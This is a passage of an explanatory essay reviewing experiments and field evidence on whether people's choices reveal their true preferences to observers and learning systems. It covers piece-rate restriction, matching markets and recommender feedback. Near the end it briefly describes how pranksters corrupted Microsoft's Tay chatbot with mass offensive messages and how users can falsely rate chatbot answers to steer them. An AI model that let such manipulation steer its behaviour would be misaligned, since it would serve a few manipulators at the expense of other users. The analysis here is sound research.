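The students first played five rounds that ended after the first week, and talented workers chose low output in only 3% of them. They then played 20 rounds of the full game, with a new partner each time. In these rounds, talented workers chose low output in the first week 62% of the time, with the rate rising from about half in the first five rounds to about two-thirds in the rest. In the final two weeks, when they no longer had a reason to hide their talent, they chose high output 97% of the time.

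Charness and colleagues also ran two versions with competition. One had twice as many firms as workers, so each worker had offers from two firms. The other had twice as many workers as firms, and a firm could offer its stand to someone else after the first week. The expected gains in the table are calculated from the rents and offers the firms actually chose.

| Version | Loss from hiding | Expected gain from hiding | Talented workers who hid |
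|---|---|---|---|
| First week only | 12.5 | 0 | 3% |
| Full game, no competition | 12.5 | 29 | 62% |
| Twice as many firms | 12.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Twice as many workers | 12.5 | 5 | 12% |

The loss is the same in every row, so the differences come from the gain. With extra firms, a worker who showed her talent still had at least one offer at the low rent 97% of the time. With extra workers, firms nearly always charged a talented worker the high rent, but one who hid her talent risked losing the stand. Hiding talent therefore wasn't worthwhile in either version, although β was no higher than before. As with the majority vote on dinner, a much lower β is enough for honesty when a person can't gain much from the observer's response.

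The model fits the second row less well, where workers were honest 38% of the time although hiding paid more than twice what it cost. This version had only 14 talented workers, of whom nine hid in most rounds, four never did, and one seemed to choose almost at random. A β below the threshold makes lying profitable, but it doesn't let an observer conclude that any particular person is lying.

### Stuffing envelopes

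In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) had students do real work instead of choosing "high" or "low" effort on a screen. Students at Texas Tech University stuffed envelopes for the university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods, earning 20 cents per envelope in the first. In the baseline version, the rate stayed the same in the second period. In the individual version, it fell to 10 cents for anyone who had completed more than 29 envelopes in the first. The workers knew this rule in advance, so they didn't have to guess how an employer would respond.

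In the baseline version, the median number of envelopes completed was 34 in the first period and 44.5 in the second. A worker with this ability who stopped at 29 in the first period would lose $1.00 in that period and gain about $4.45 in the second. A dollar was worth the same in either period, so β was 1. Full effort would have been the better choice only if β had been above 4.45.

The threshold was higher for slower workers. Someone who could complete just 30 envelopes would lose only 20 cents by stopping at 29 and might gain about $4, so full effort would have required a β of about 20. Everyone who could pass 29 had a reason to hold back, because even the fastest workers, who could complete 54 envelopes and then 63, would lose $5.00 by stopping there and gain $6.30.

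In the baseline version, 24% of the 42 workers completed 29 envelopes or fewer, compared with 71% of the 45 workers in the individual version. More than a third of all workers in the individual version stopped at exactly 28 or 29, compared with 2% in the baseline version. If the two groups were equally able, about 62% of the workers in the individual version who could have completed more than 29 envelopes chose not to, the same percentage as in the food stand game without competition.

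Some of the others may have lost count or preferred to work at full speed. Cardella and Depew point out that students may have worked harder because the envelopes were for their own university's alumni association. A worker who enjoys helping the association gives up more than money by slowing down, so a threshold calculated from wages alone is too high for her.

Workers who held back were also less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less. In the baseline version, average output rose from 34.6 envelopes in the first period to 44.7 in the second. A person who spends months posing as less able may therefore become less able, which would make the observer's false inference partly true.

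### Holding back as a group

Cardella and Depew also tested a rule under which the rate fell to 10 cents for everyone in a group of seven if four or more of them completed over 29 envelopes. Only 29% of workers completed 29 or fewer envelopes under this rule, which wasn't significantly different from the baseline 24%.

A worker could change the rate only if exactly three of the other six passed 29. If each of the six passed it as often as the average worker in this version, the chance of that was about 17%. By giving up $1.00, the median worker could expect to gain about 76 cents (17% of $4.45), so full effort was the better choice.

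In a final version, the seven workers could talk privately for three minutes before they started. They couldn't enforce an agreement, because they worked behind screens and the experimenter counted the envelopes in private. Even so, 53% of workers stayed at or below 29 envelopes.

The conversation may have changed which choice paid workers more, as well as what they felt they ought to do. If each of the others had a 47% chance of passing 29, a worker had a 31% chance of deciding the rate and could expect to gain about $1.38 by holding back, more than the $1.00 it would cost. Once enough people expect the others to hold back, it pays each of them to do the same. Making each person one of many gives an observer less protection if those people can talk to each other.

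The evidence for this last effect is weaker than for the individual rule, because people who have talked together don't act independently and there were only seven such groups. In a group-by-group comparison with the baseline version, median output was significantly lower (p = 0.03), but the drop in average output was not quite significant (p = 0.11).

The most direct test of the threshold in the result by Fickinger and colleagues would change β in small steps while keeping the observer's rule fixed. Neither the food stand game nor the envelope task does this, but the envelope task could if the experimenters kept the individual rule and shortened the second period. Each minute of that period was worth about 44 cents to a median worker who held back in the first, so she should stop holding back when the second period is shorter than about 2¼ minutes (β above 4.45). Someone who could complete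 only 30 envelopes should continue to hold back until it was shorter than about half a minute. As β rose, the number of people holding back should fall gradually, because people's thresholds differ.

### Higher stakes on both sides

Raising the stakes isn't the same as raising β. If every lunch and every dinner became five times as valuable to Ida, she would lose five times as much from a false lunch and could gain five times as much, so her best choice would stay the same. In the model, only the ratio of the loss to the possible gain matters.

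The size of the stakes also matters in experiments. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and central planners. Productive firms could pose as ordinary ones to avoid a tougher target. Players learned to do this slowly, and some never did. When Cooper and colleagues raised the payments fivefold, significantly more of the early play was strategic, most likely because larger payments made it worth thinking harder about the game. Managers also played more strategically when the instructions referred to planners and managers instead of using abstract terms, but the wording made little difference to students.

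People might therefore be honest when little is at stake only because they haven't noticed that they could gain by lying. An observer who tested a system with small rewards could find nearly everyone honest, then find many more lies once people used it for something important, even though β hadn't changed.

People also need to believe that the observer will act on what they reveal. Cardella and Depew describe an experiment from 1998 in which most of the productive workers did not try to hide their productivity. The players who set the quotas seldom raised them after seeing high output, so the workers had little to fear from being honest.

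Larger rewards don't necessarily help people see which choice is best for them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The answer is about 8%, but most people's answers are far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is.

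Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two on a different kind of problem for a possible bonus. Some were randomly offered a bonus of about $1.30 and others about $130, which was more than a typical participant's monthly income. The larger bonus increased the time students spent on each question by about 40%. But in five of the six kinds of task, students offered the larger bonus made about as many errors as those offered the smaller one. They did significantly better only on a test of quick, intuitive mistakes. With the larger bonus, error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%.

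This surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% from no bonus to the small bonus, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one.

Even a high β therefore can't prevent honest mistakes. Ida has eaten pie and lasagne many times, but she could easily misjudge which insurance policy is best for her, or which plan is best in a demonstration with many steps and uncertain results.

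The two findings are consistent if players in a simple game can work out how to gain by lying, while many people can't solve the cancer problem however long they think. Enke and colleagues note that higher stakes often bring behaviour in strategic games closer to what theory predicts. Larger rewards could then make people better at misleading an observer without making their honest choices any more accurate.

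### Votes that may not count

An experimenter can also change the weight on the observer's response by making it uncertain whether the observer will respond. This uncertainty arises when economists survey the public about the value of things that nobody sells, such as a clean lake. They might ask whether a household would pay $50 in extra tax to have the lake cleaned. The household pays nothing by answering yes, and it may doubt that the government will ever look at the answers.

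Carson, Groves and List (2014) write in *Consequentiality* that researchers who use such surveys typically hold one of two views. Some think people always answer truthfully, and others think they do so only when it is in their interest. On the second view, a single yes-or-no question is a vote between two outcomes, and as we saw with pie and lasagne, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. People should then answer truthfully if there is any chance their vote will count, and a larger chance shouldn't make them more truthful. If there is no chance, the theory makes no prediction, because every answer leads to the same result.

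Carson and colleagues tested their theory in a field experiment in which people voted on whether to provide a public good. They report that the results were consistent with the theory.

The prediction holds only if people get nothing from the answer itself. Suppose cleaning the lake is worth $30 to a household, so it would lose $20 if the $50 tax went ahead. The household has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, and the vote has a probability p of taking effect. Saying yes then costs the household 20p cents on average. If it gets a pleasure worth one cent from saying yes to a friendly interviewer, it will say yes whenever p is below 5%. A household that values the lake at $48 would lose only $2, so it will say yes whenever p is below 50%. Because households switch to the truthful answer at different values of p, the share of truthful answers rises gradually as p increases.

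In this example, lowering p makes the answer itself matter more relative to its consequences, which is the same as raising β. But here, raising β makes the answers less truthful, because the pleasure of saying yes has nothing to do with the lake, just as the tedium of making pastry had nothing to do with how much Ida would enjoy a pie from the robot.

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, ran a field experiment with choices that ranged from binding payments to decisions with no direct financial consequences. How much people were willing to pay depended on how much influence they thought their answers would have, and the effect looks more gradual than all-or-nothing. However, experimenters can't randomly assign people's beliefs about their influence. Someone who badly wants a project may be more likely to believe that the survey matters, in which case belief and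 willingness to pay would rise together even if everyone answered truthfully.

An experimenter can avoid that problem by setting the probability and telling people what it is. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, propose this to test whether people care about a decision itself as well as its results. A person who cares only about results should make the same choice at any probability above zero, because lowering the probability makes every result of her decision less likely in the same proportion. If her choice changes with the probability, she must also care about the act of choosing.

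Chen and Schonger study moral motives, but their method could also test the threshold for honesty. Suppose the robot follows its usual majority rule, but looks at Ida's lunch only with probability q and otherwise chooses dinner without regard to it. If her β is 0.2 when the robot always looks, it becomes 0.2/q. Her threshold on the day when Tomas cooks curry and Ruth cooks lasagne is 4/9, so she should cook lasagne if q is above 45% and pie if it is below. This would let the experimenter change β without changing the food or what the robot does when it looks.

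### Likes, skips and listening time

The experiments so far tested people who had something to hide or a proposal to vote on. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to the robot that cooks only for Ida, in which a system tries to learn what a person likes to please them. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online, then excluded those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results, which left 657.

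Each participant listened to two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip any song. The music player chose songs at random, so participants' actions could not affect which songs came next. Cen and colleagues varied only what participants believed. They told half of them that the system would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no such information.

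People who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered, a ratio of about 1.8 (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The group given no information was in between. All three groups heard songs from the same collection, so an observer comparing their likes would see apparent differences in opinion that came only from a sentence in the instructions.

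The promise of recommendations also changed what people did:

| Measure | Effect of expecting recommendations |
|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player, such as pausing or jumping ahead | 6.9 more |
| Average listening time per song | about 18% shorter |

A like takes one click and doesn't change how the song sounds, so the loss from a false like is close to zero. No β can prevent false likes, just as no β could settle which of two equal favourites Ida would cook. Listening time is harder to fake, because the listener has to sit through a bad song or give up a good one. Participants who learned that the system was tracking listening time didn't significantly change their average listening time or number of quick skips. Weak evidence suggested that they varied their listening time more from song to song, but it wasn't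 significant after Cen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

We would expect this if people mostly adjust the signals that require the least sacrifice. But the promise of recommendations shortened listening times, so some people may have given up a little enjoyment to tell the system more. They gave up very little in a five-minute session, since another song began as soon as they skipped one.

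Participants might also have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think this wasn't the main cause. Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so the comparison was hard to guess. People who heard only about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes, which their instructions didn't mention. The promise of recommendations also affected age groups differently, with under-35s making 5.6 more quick skips and older people only 1.3 more.

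The second reason is the most persuasive, because it suggests that people had a model of the system and worked out what no longer mattered. The first is weaker, because someone who hears that a system will learn her tastes may press more buttons to be a helpful participant, even if she doesn't care about the recommendations.

Cen and colleagues found no significant difference in how information about the system's learning affected participants who expected recommendations and those who didn't. This fits less well with the idea that people were trying to get better recommendations, because the information should then have mattered more to those who expected them. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may bring habits from services such as Spotify, where their behaviour does affect what they hear. If so, people may continue to signal even when they have nothing to gain, and an observer couldn't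 prevent this just by promising to ignore what it sees.

The promise had a larger effect on people who used music services more than once a week, who added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for less frequent users. Frequent users probably care more about good recommendations, which means a lower β, so the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. But they are also more familiar with recommendation systems, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

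After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. They had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten runs. On average, it classed 47% of answers as clearly reporting strategic behaviour, 28% as reporting none and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is a rough estimate, because it had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to report it.

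The answers show that many people were trying to inform the system. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Others avoided pressing "like" on a song they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists. Some used private browsing so that a passing interest wouldn't affect later recommendations. A few wanted to confuse the system, including one who pressed "like" on things they disliked on YouTube so that it couldn't "pigeonhole" them.

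For most of these people, the system was a helper with roughly the same goal, as in the game with one principal, and they used false likes to teach it. The person who gave Blink-182 a thumbs-up didn't like the song but wanted the system to play punk. A system that took the thumbs-up literally would wrongly conclude that the person liked the song, while one that treated every like as a request would misinterpret likes from people who just enjoyed what they were hearing.

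## Evidence from workplaces, matching programmes and online platforms

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets how much a person loses by making a false choice, and usually only that person knows what she wants or how much she could produce. But the choices have real consequences, and people may have years to learn how an observer will respond.

### Holding back in a machine shop

Under piece rates, a factory pays each worker for every item he makes, so all his pay comes from his own work. If that were enough to make people's choices reveal what they can do, workers who wanted more money would work at full speed.

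In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), the sociologist Donald Roy instead found through participant observation that the machine operatives restricted their output "day in and day out". They did this in several ways, only one of which was keeping to a ceiling the group had agreed on, which they called a "bogey".

Workers often held back because they feared a rate cut. Employers cut piece rates partly because they cared how one group's earnings compared with another's, so a man who earned too much could end up with less for each piece. Suppose a machinist gets 5 cents a piece and can make 24 pieces an hour comfortably or 30 at full speed. He would want an extra 15 cents an hour to work at full speed. If his manager sees him make 30, the rate will fall to 4 cents, and he will earn $1.20 an hour at full speed, the same as he earned working comfortably at the old rate.

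| Hourly output | Worth to him at 5 cents | Worth to him at 4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pieces | $1.20 | $0.96 |
| 30 pieces, less 15 cents for effort | $1.35 | $1.05 |

Working at full speed gains him 15 cents an hour until the cut. After the cut he can earn at most $1.05 an hour, 15 cents less than if he had held back. Full speed is therefore worthwhile only if he works longer before the cut than after it. If the manager takes a week to react and the machinist stays for another 50 weeks, β is 1/50, but it would have to be above 1 for full speed to be worthwhile.

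His own-work share is then about 2%, although every cent he earns comes from his own work. His output this week determines this week's pay, but it also determines the terms for the next 50 weeks, which matter far more to him. He also has to keep holding back for as long as he wants to keep the rate, so his manager might never see what he can do, whereas workers in the envelope experiment could drop the pretence in the second period.

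Workers also watch each other's output. In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about a union that had fined members for exceeding its production ceiling. A worker under such a ceiling might hold back even if he trusted his employer never to cut the rate.

Many American union agreements have tried to deal with the cause by forbidding rate cuts or giving the union a say in setting rates. These rules provide the commitment that the central planner in the ratchet models couldn't make. Where they worked, unions that had traditionally opposed incentive pay often came to accept it, at least passively. That acceptance is weak evidence about output, though, since a union can stop objecting to piece rates without its members working any faster.

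Cardella and Depew note that there is plenty of anecdotal evidence of the ratchet effect in workplaces, but that it is hard to identify workers who are restricting their output. A worker with low output may be afraid of a rate cut or of his colleagues, or he may just be slow. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know how much he could have produced. A factory could partly separate these causes by guaranteeing the current rate for a year to some randomly chosen workers and for a month to others. If the first group produced more, the difference would show how much the others were holding back for fear of a rate cut.

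### Applicants who turn down money

Matching programmes test a different part of the theory. An applicant to a training programme submits a ranked list, which gives her no reward in itself, so β is 0. But the designers have chosen a rule under which ranking programmes honestly is still her best strategy.

The rule is called *deferred acceptance*. The computer first sends each applicant to the programme at the top of her list. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Each rejected applicant then goes to the next programme on her list, which may drop someone it was keeping to make room for her. This continues until every applicant either has a place or has been rejected by every programme on her list.

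Suppose Ida, Tomas and Ruth apply to two cookery schools with one place each. Ida's favourite school prefers Tomas and rejects her. Her second choice has provisionally accepted Ruth, but it prefers Ida, so it gives Ida the place instead. Ida lost nothing by trying for her favourite first. If Ruth's place had been final as soon as she got it, Ida would have had a reason to rank her second choice first.

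Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because applicants here are assumed to care only about their own placement. The American programme for new doctors uses a modified version in which applicants can occasionally gain by misreporting their preferences. But *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) cites simulations in which at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could have gained this way.

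He surveyed 579 medical students at 23 schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists and before they knew their results. Of these, 17% said their list didn't match their true preferences. About 5% said they had chosen it strategically, and only two people said they had made a mistake. The remaining 11% gave other reasons, often to do with family or location. Some of this last group may have been honest in the economist's sense. A student who puts a hospital first because her husband works nearby may say she likes another programme better, but the hospital may well be where she most wants to go.

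Rees-Jones checked the answers by asking students to predict how satisfied they would be at each of their top four programmes. These predictions matched the order of the list less closely among students who said they had misreported, so the answers seem to partly reflect what people did.

These self-reports don't show how many people misreport, since some may not admit it. In a survey at another medical school, reported in *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020), 63% of third-year students said their view of their own competitiveness would have at least a moderate influence on their lists. These students hadn't yet made their lists, and some may have been thinking about where to apply rather than how to rank programmes.

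An observer can better judge whether choices reveal preferences if one option is plainly worth more than another. *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, describes such a case in Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious and had no conditions, and programmes never saw the applicants' lists. The organisers also told applicants repeatedly that a false list could only hurt them.

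In 2014 and 2015, applicants submitted 704 ranked lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded places. In 137 of these lists (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The two errors were about equally common. Anyone who took these lists at face value would conclude that about a fifth of these applicants preferred not to receive a scholarship.

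Hassidim and colleagues can call this an error because they assume that people would rather have the money, which is the kind of modest assumption Köszegi and Rabin recommend. No similar assumption lets them detect an applicant who ranks her second-favourite programme first, so 19.5% is a minimum. Surveys would have missed many of even the obvious errors. Of 53 people who had made one and answered a later survey, only 29 reported it.

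### Small losses and slim chances

The errors cost applicants less than the size of the scholarships suggests. Hassidim and colleagues reran the match with corrected lists for the 130 applicants whose latest list contained an error. Moving the funded place to just above the unfunded one gave three more people a scholarship, and moving it to the top of the list gave ten more people one. If each scholarship was worth about $2,050 a year, the value of the smallest ones, the average loss across the 130 applicants was between $47 and $158 a year. The largest scholarships were worth about 11 times as much as the smallest.

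Applicants whom no programme was willing to take were more than twice as likely to make these errors as those ranked by at least one programme. They may have found the rules harder to understand, or guessed that they had no chance of funding and not bothered to think about their choices. The two most common explanations in the survey were that their chances were slim and that they wanted to improve their chances of admission. The second is a misunderstanding of the rules, but the first could be accurate.

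An experiment by the economist Shengwu Li helps separate the effect of low ability from that of a low place in the picking order. Groups of four people ranked four cash prizes, and a random score determined who picked first. Hassidim and colleagues found that 29% of the lists didn't put the prizes in order of value. People with the lowest score were about 37 percentage points more likely to submit such a list than people with the highest. Since the scores were random, the difference can't come from ability.

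Someone with the lowest score usually picks last and gets whatever is left, so the order of her list rarely matters. People seem to take more care when their list is likely to affect what they get. But not all the errors are harmless, since a false list cost the person who submitted it 21 cents on average, when average winnings were 64 cents a round.

Submitting a false list might also be sensible. Suppose an applicant thinks she has a 3% chance of a scholarship worth $4,000. Including it on her list is worth $120 to her on average, but also gives her a 97% chance of being disappointed. She does better to leave it out if she would pay more than about $124 to avoid that disappointment. Her list then affects her directly, so β isn't 0, but the direct effect makes her less honest, as the pleasure of saying yes to an interviewer did.

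The data also do not show how applicants respond to larger stakes. Across the Israeli programmes, the share of lists with an obvious error ranged from 9% to 29%. But programmes with larger scholarships may also differ in prestige, subject and the strength of their applicants, and any of these might explain a lower error rate.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided some of these problems by asking 1,714 medical students who had recently submitted their real lists to rank five imaginary programmes. Each programme was worth a gift card of a stated value, so there was little doubt about what the students should prefer. Every student had some chance of a place at every programme, so a false list always lowered the student's expected payment. Yet 23% submitted a false list, despite having just used much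 the same method in the real match.

### Seeing that honesty is best

These applicants had an incentive to be honest, but many didn't recognise it. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation. He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, from the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. He proves that these are exactly the strategies a person with a certain kind of limited reasoning can recognise as best.

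Two kinds of auction show the difference. Suppose a painting is worth $10 to Ruth. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, she should stay in until it reaches $10. Leaving at $6 gets her nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at $10 gets her nothing at worst, so staying is obviously at least as good.

In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, her best bid is again $10. If she bids $10, she might lose and get nothing, while if she bids $12, she might win and pay only $2, which gains her $8. Someone who compares only the worst outcome of bidding $10 with the best outcome of bidding $12 will find the higher bid tempting. To see that a bid of $10 would have done just as well when the price was $2, she has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids.

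Deferred acceptance has the same problem. An honest list might leave an applicant without a place, while a list with her second choice at the top might get her that second choice. To see that this is no reason to lie, she has to work out what each list would get her if everyone else's choices stayed the same. Rees-Jones cites a proof that no *stable* matching method passes Li's test. A method is stable if it never leaves an applicant and a programme who would both prefer each other to what they got.

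Li's test is another reason to want a high β. Under the majority rule, pie is Ida's best lunch if β is above 4/9, but it is obviously best only if β is at least 10/3. If she makes pie, dinner might be curry, and she would get 10β in total. If she makes lasagne, Tomas and Ruth might both make pie, and she would get 7β + 10. Li's test requires the first total to be at least as large as the second.

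Ida's 10/3 is the same number as her threshold for every possible rule. The two match because, when β is above M/γ, the general bound for one lunch and one dinner, honesty with the worst possible dinner is better than any lie with the best possible dinner. Fickinger and colleagues don't mention this, but their bound therefore makes honesty obviously dominant as well as best. To see that honesty is best, Ida only needs to know how much she likes each lunch and how much a dinner could be worth to her.

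### Feeds that learn from clicks

Online platforms usually don't disclose their rules, so users have to guess what the system will infer from a click. Many try to influence the system anyway. Nearly half of the participants in the music-player experiment reported doing so on the services they normally used. Cen and colleagues mention people who keep several accounts for different moods, and tutorials on how to "train" social media feeds.

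They also discuss a 2023 model by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, in which users exaggerate how their tastes differ from other people's. The model predicts that this particularly affects minorities. Suppose a music service plays a new listener five pop songs and five jazz songs. Her enjoyment would be 6 for each pop song and 8 for each jazz song. Most people who play pop like it best, so the service will give her a pop playlist if she plays all ten songs and a jazz playlist if she skips the pop songs.

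By skipping, she loses 30 and gains 2 for every song on the playlist, so skipping is worthwhile if the playlist has more than 15 songs. The service infers that she dislikes pop, which she enjoys nearly as much as jazz. A listener who prefers pop doesn't need to skip anything, because the service already treats him as having the same tastes as most people. The choices of people with common tastes can therefore be more reliable than those of people with unusual tastes, even if both groups care equally about what they hear next.

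A platform can't easily check for this in its own records. Cen and colleagues point out that what people do on a platform depends on both the content and their beliefs about the algorithm, but the platform observes only what they do. Changing the algorithm as a test also changes the recommendations. The researchers avoided this problem in their experiment by choosing the songs at random.

People who rate a chatbot's answers lose as little by a false thumbs-down as a listener does by a false like. Someone who wants shorter answers, or wants the chatbot to agree with her politics, can mark down a good answer in the hope of changing later ones, and her rating will look the same as an honest one. She would lose more by ending a useful conversation or ignoring good advice, so those actions are better evidence of what she thinks.

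### Tay and the work accounts

Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as their real-world example when arguing for demonstrations with consequences. They give several reasons why Tay learned to make racist comments. The people who taught it knew it was learning from them. Microsoft wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment, and the pranksters among them wanted offensive entertainment. The pranksters also sent a huge number of extreme messages.

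Fickinger and colleagues compare the extreme messages to the exaggeration that succeeds when a robot averages people's demonstrations. If Tay gave each message equal weight, a few people could have a large influence, as Ida did by using no chilli at all. Writing a racist tweet from an anonymous account took the pranksters only a few seconds, so they gave up almost nothing for the fun of seeing Tay repeat it.

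Fickinger and colleagues don't test their claim that learning from work accounts would have kept Tay polite, and a single case can't settle it. People writing from work accounts differ from anonymous users in what they write about, who reads it and what they stand to lose. Pranksters might also have stayed away. If a Tay trained on work accounts had remained polite, we wouldn't know whether having more to lose had changed people's behaviour or whether different people had taught it.

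We also don't know what the pranksters wanted. If they wrote racist tweets only to corrupt the chatbot, a larger direct loss from posting might have stopped them, and Tay would have learned from people who meant what they wrote. But some may have enjoyed writing the tweets whether or not Tay learned anything. For those people, the tweets were the own-best choice, and a higher β would only have given them more reason to keep posting.
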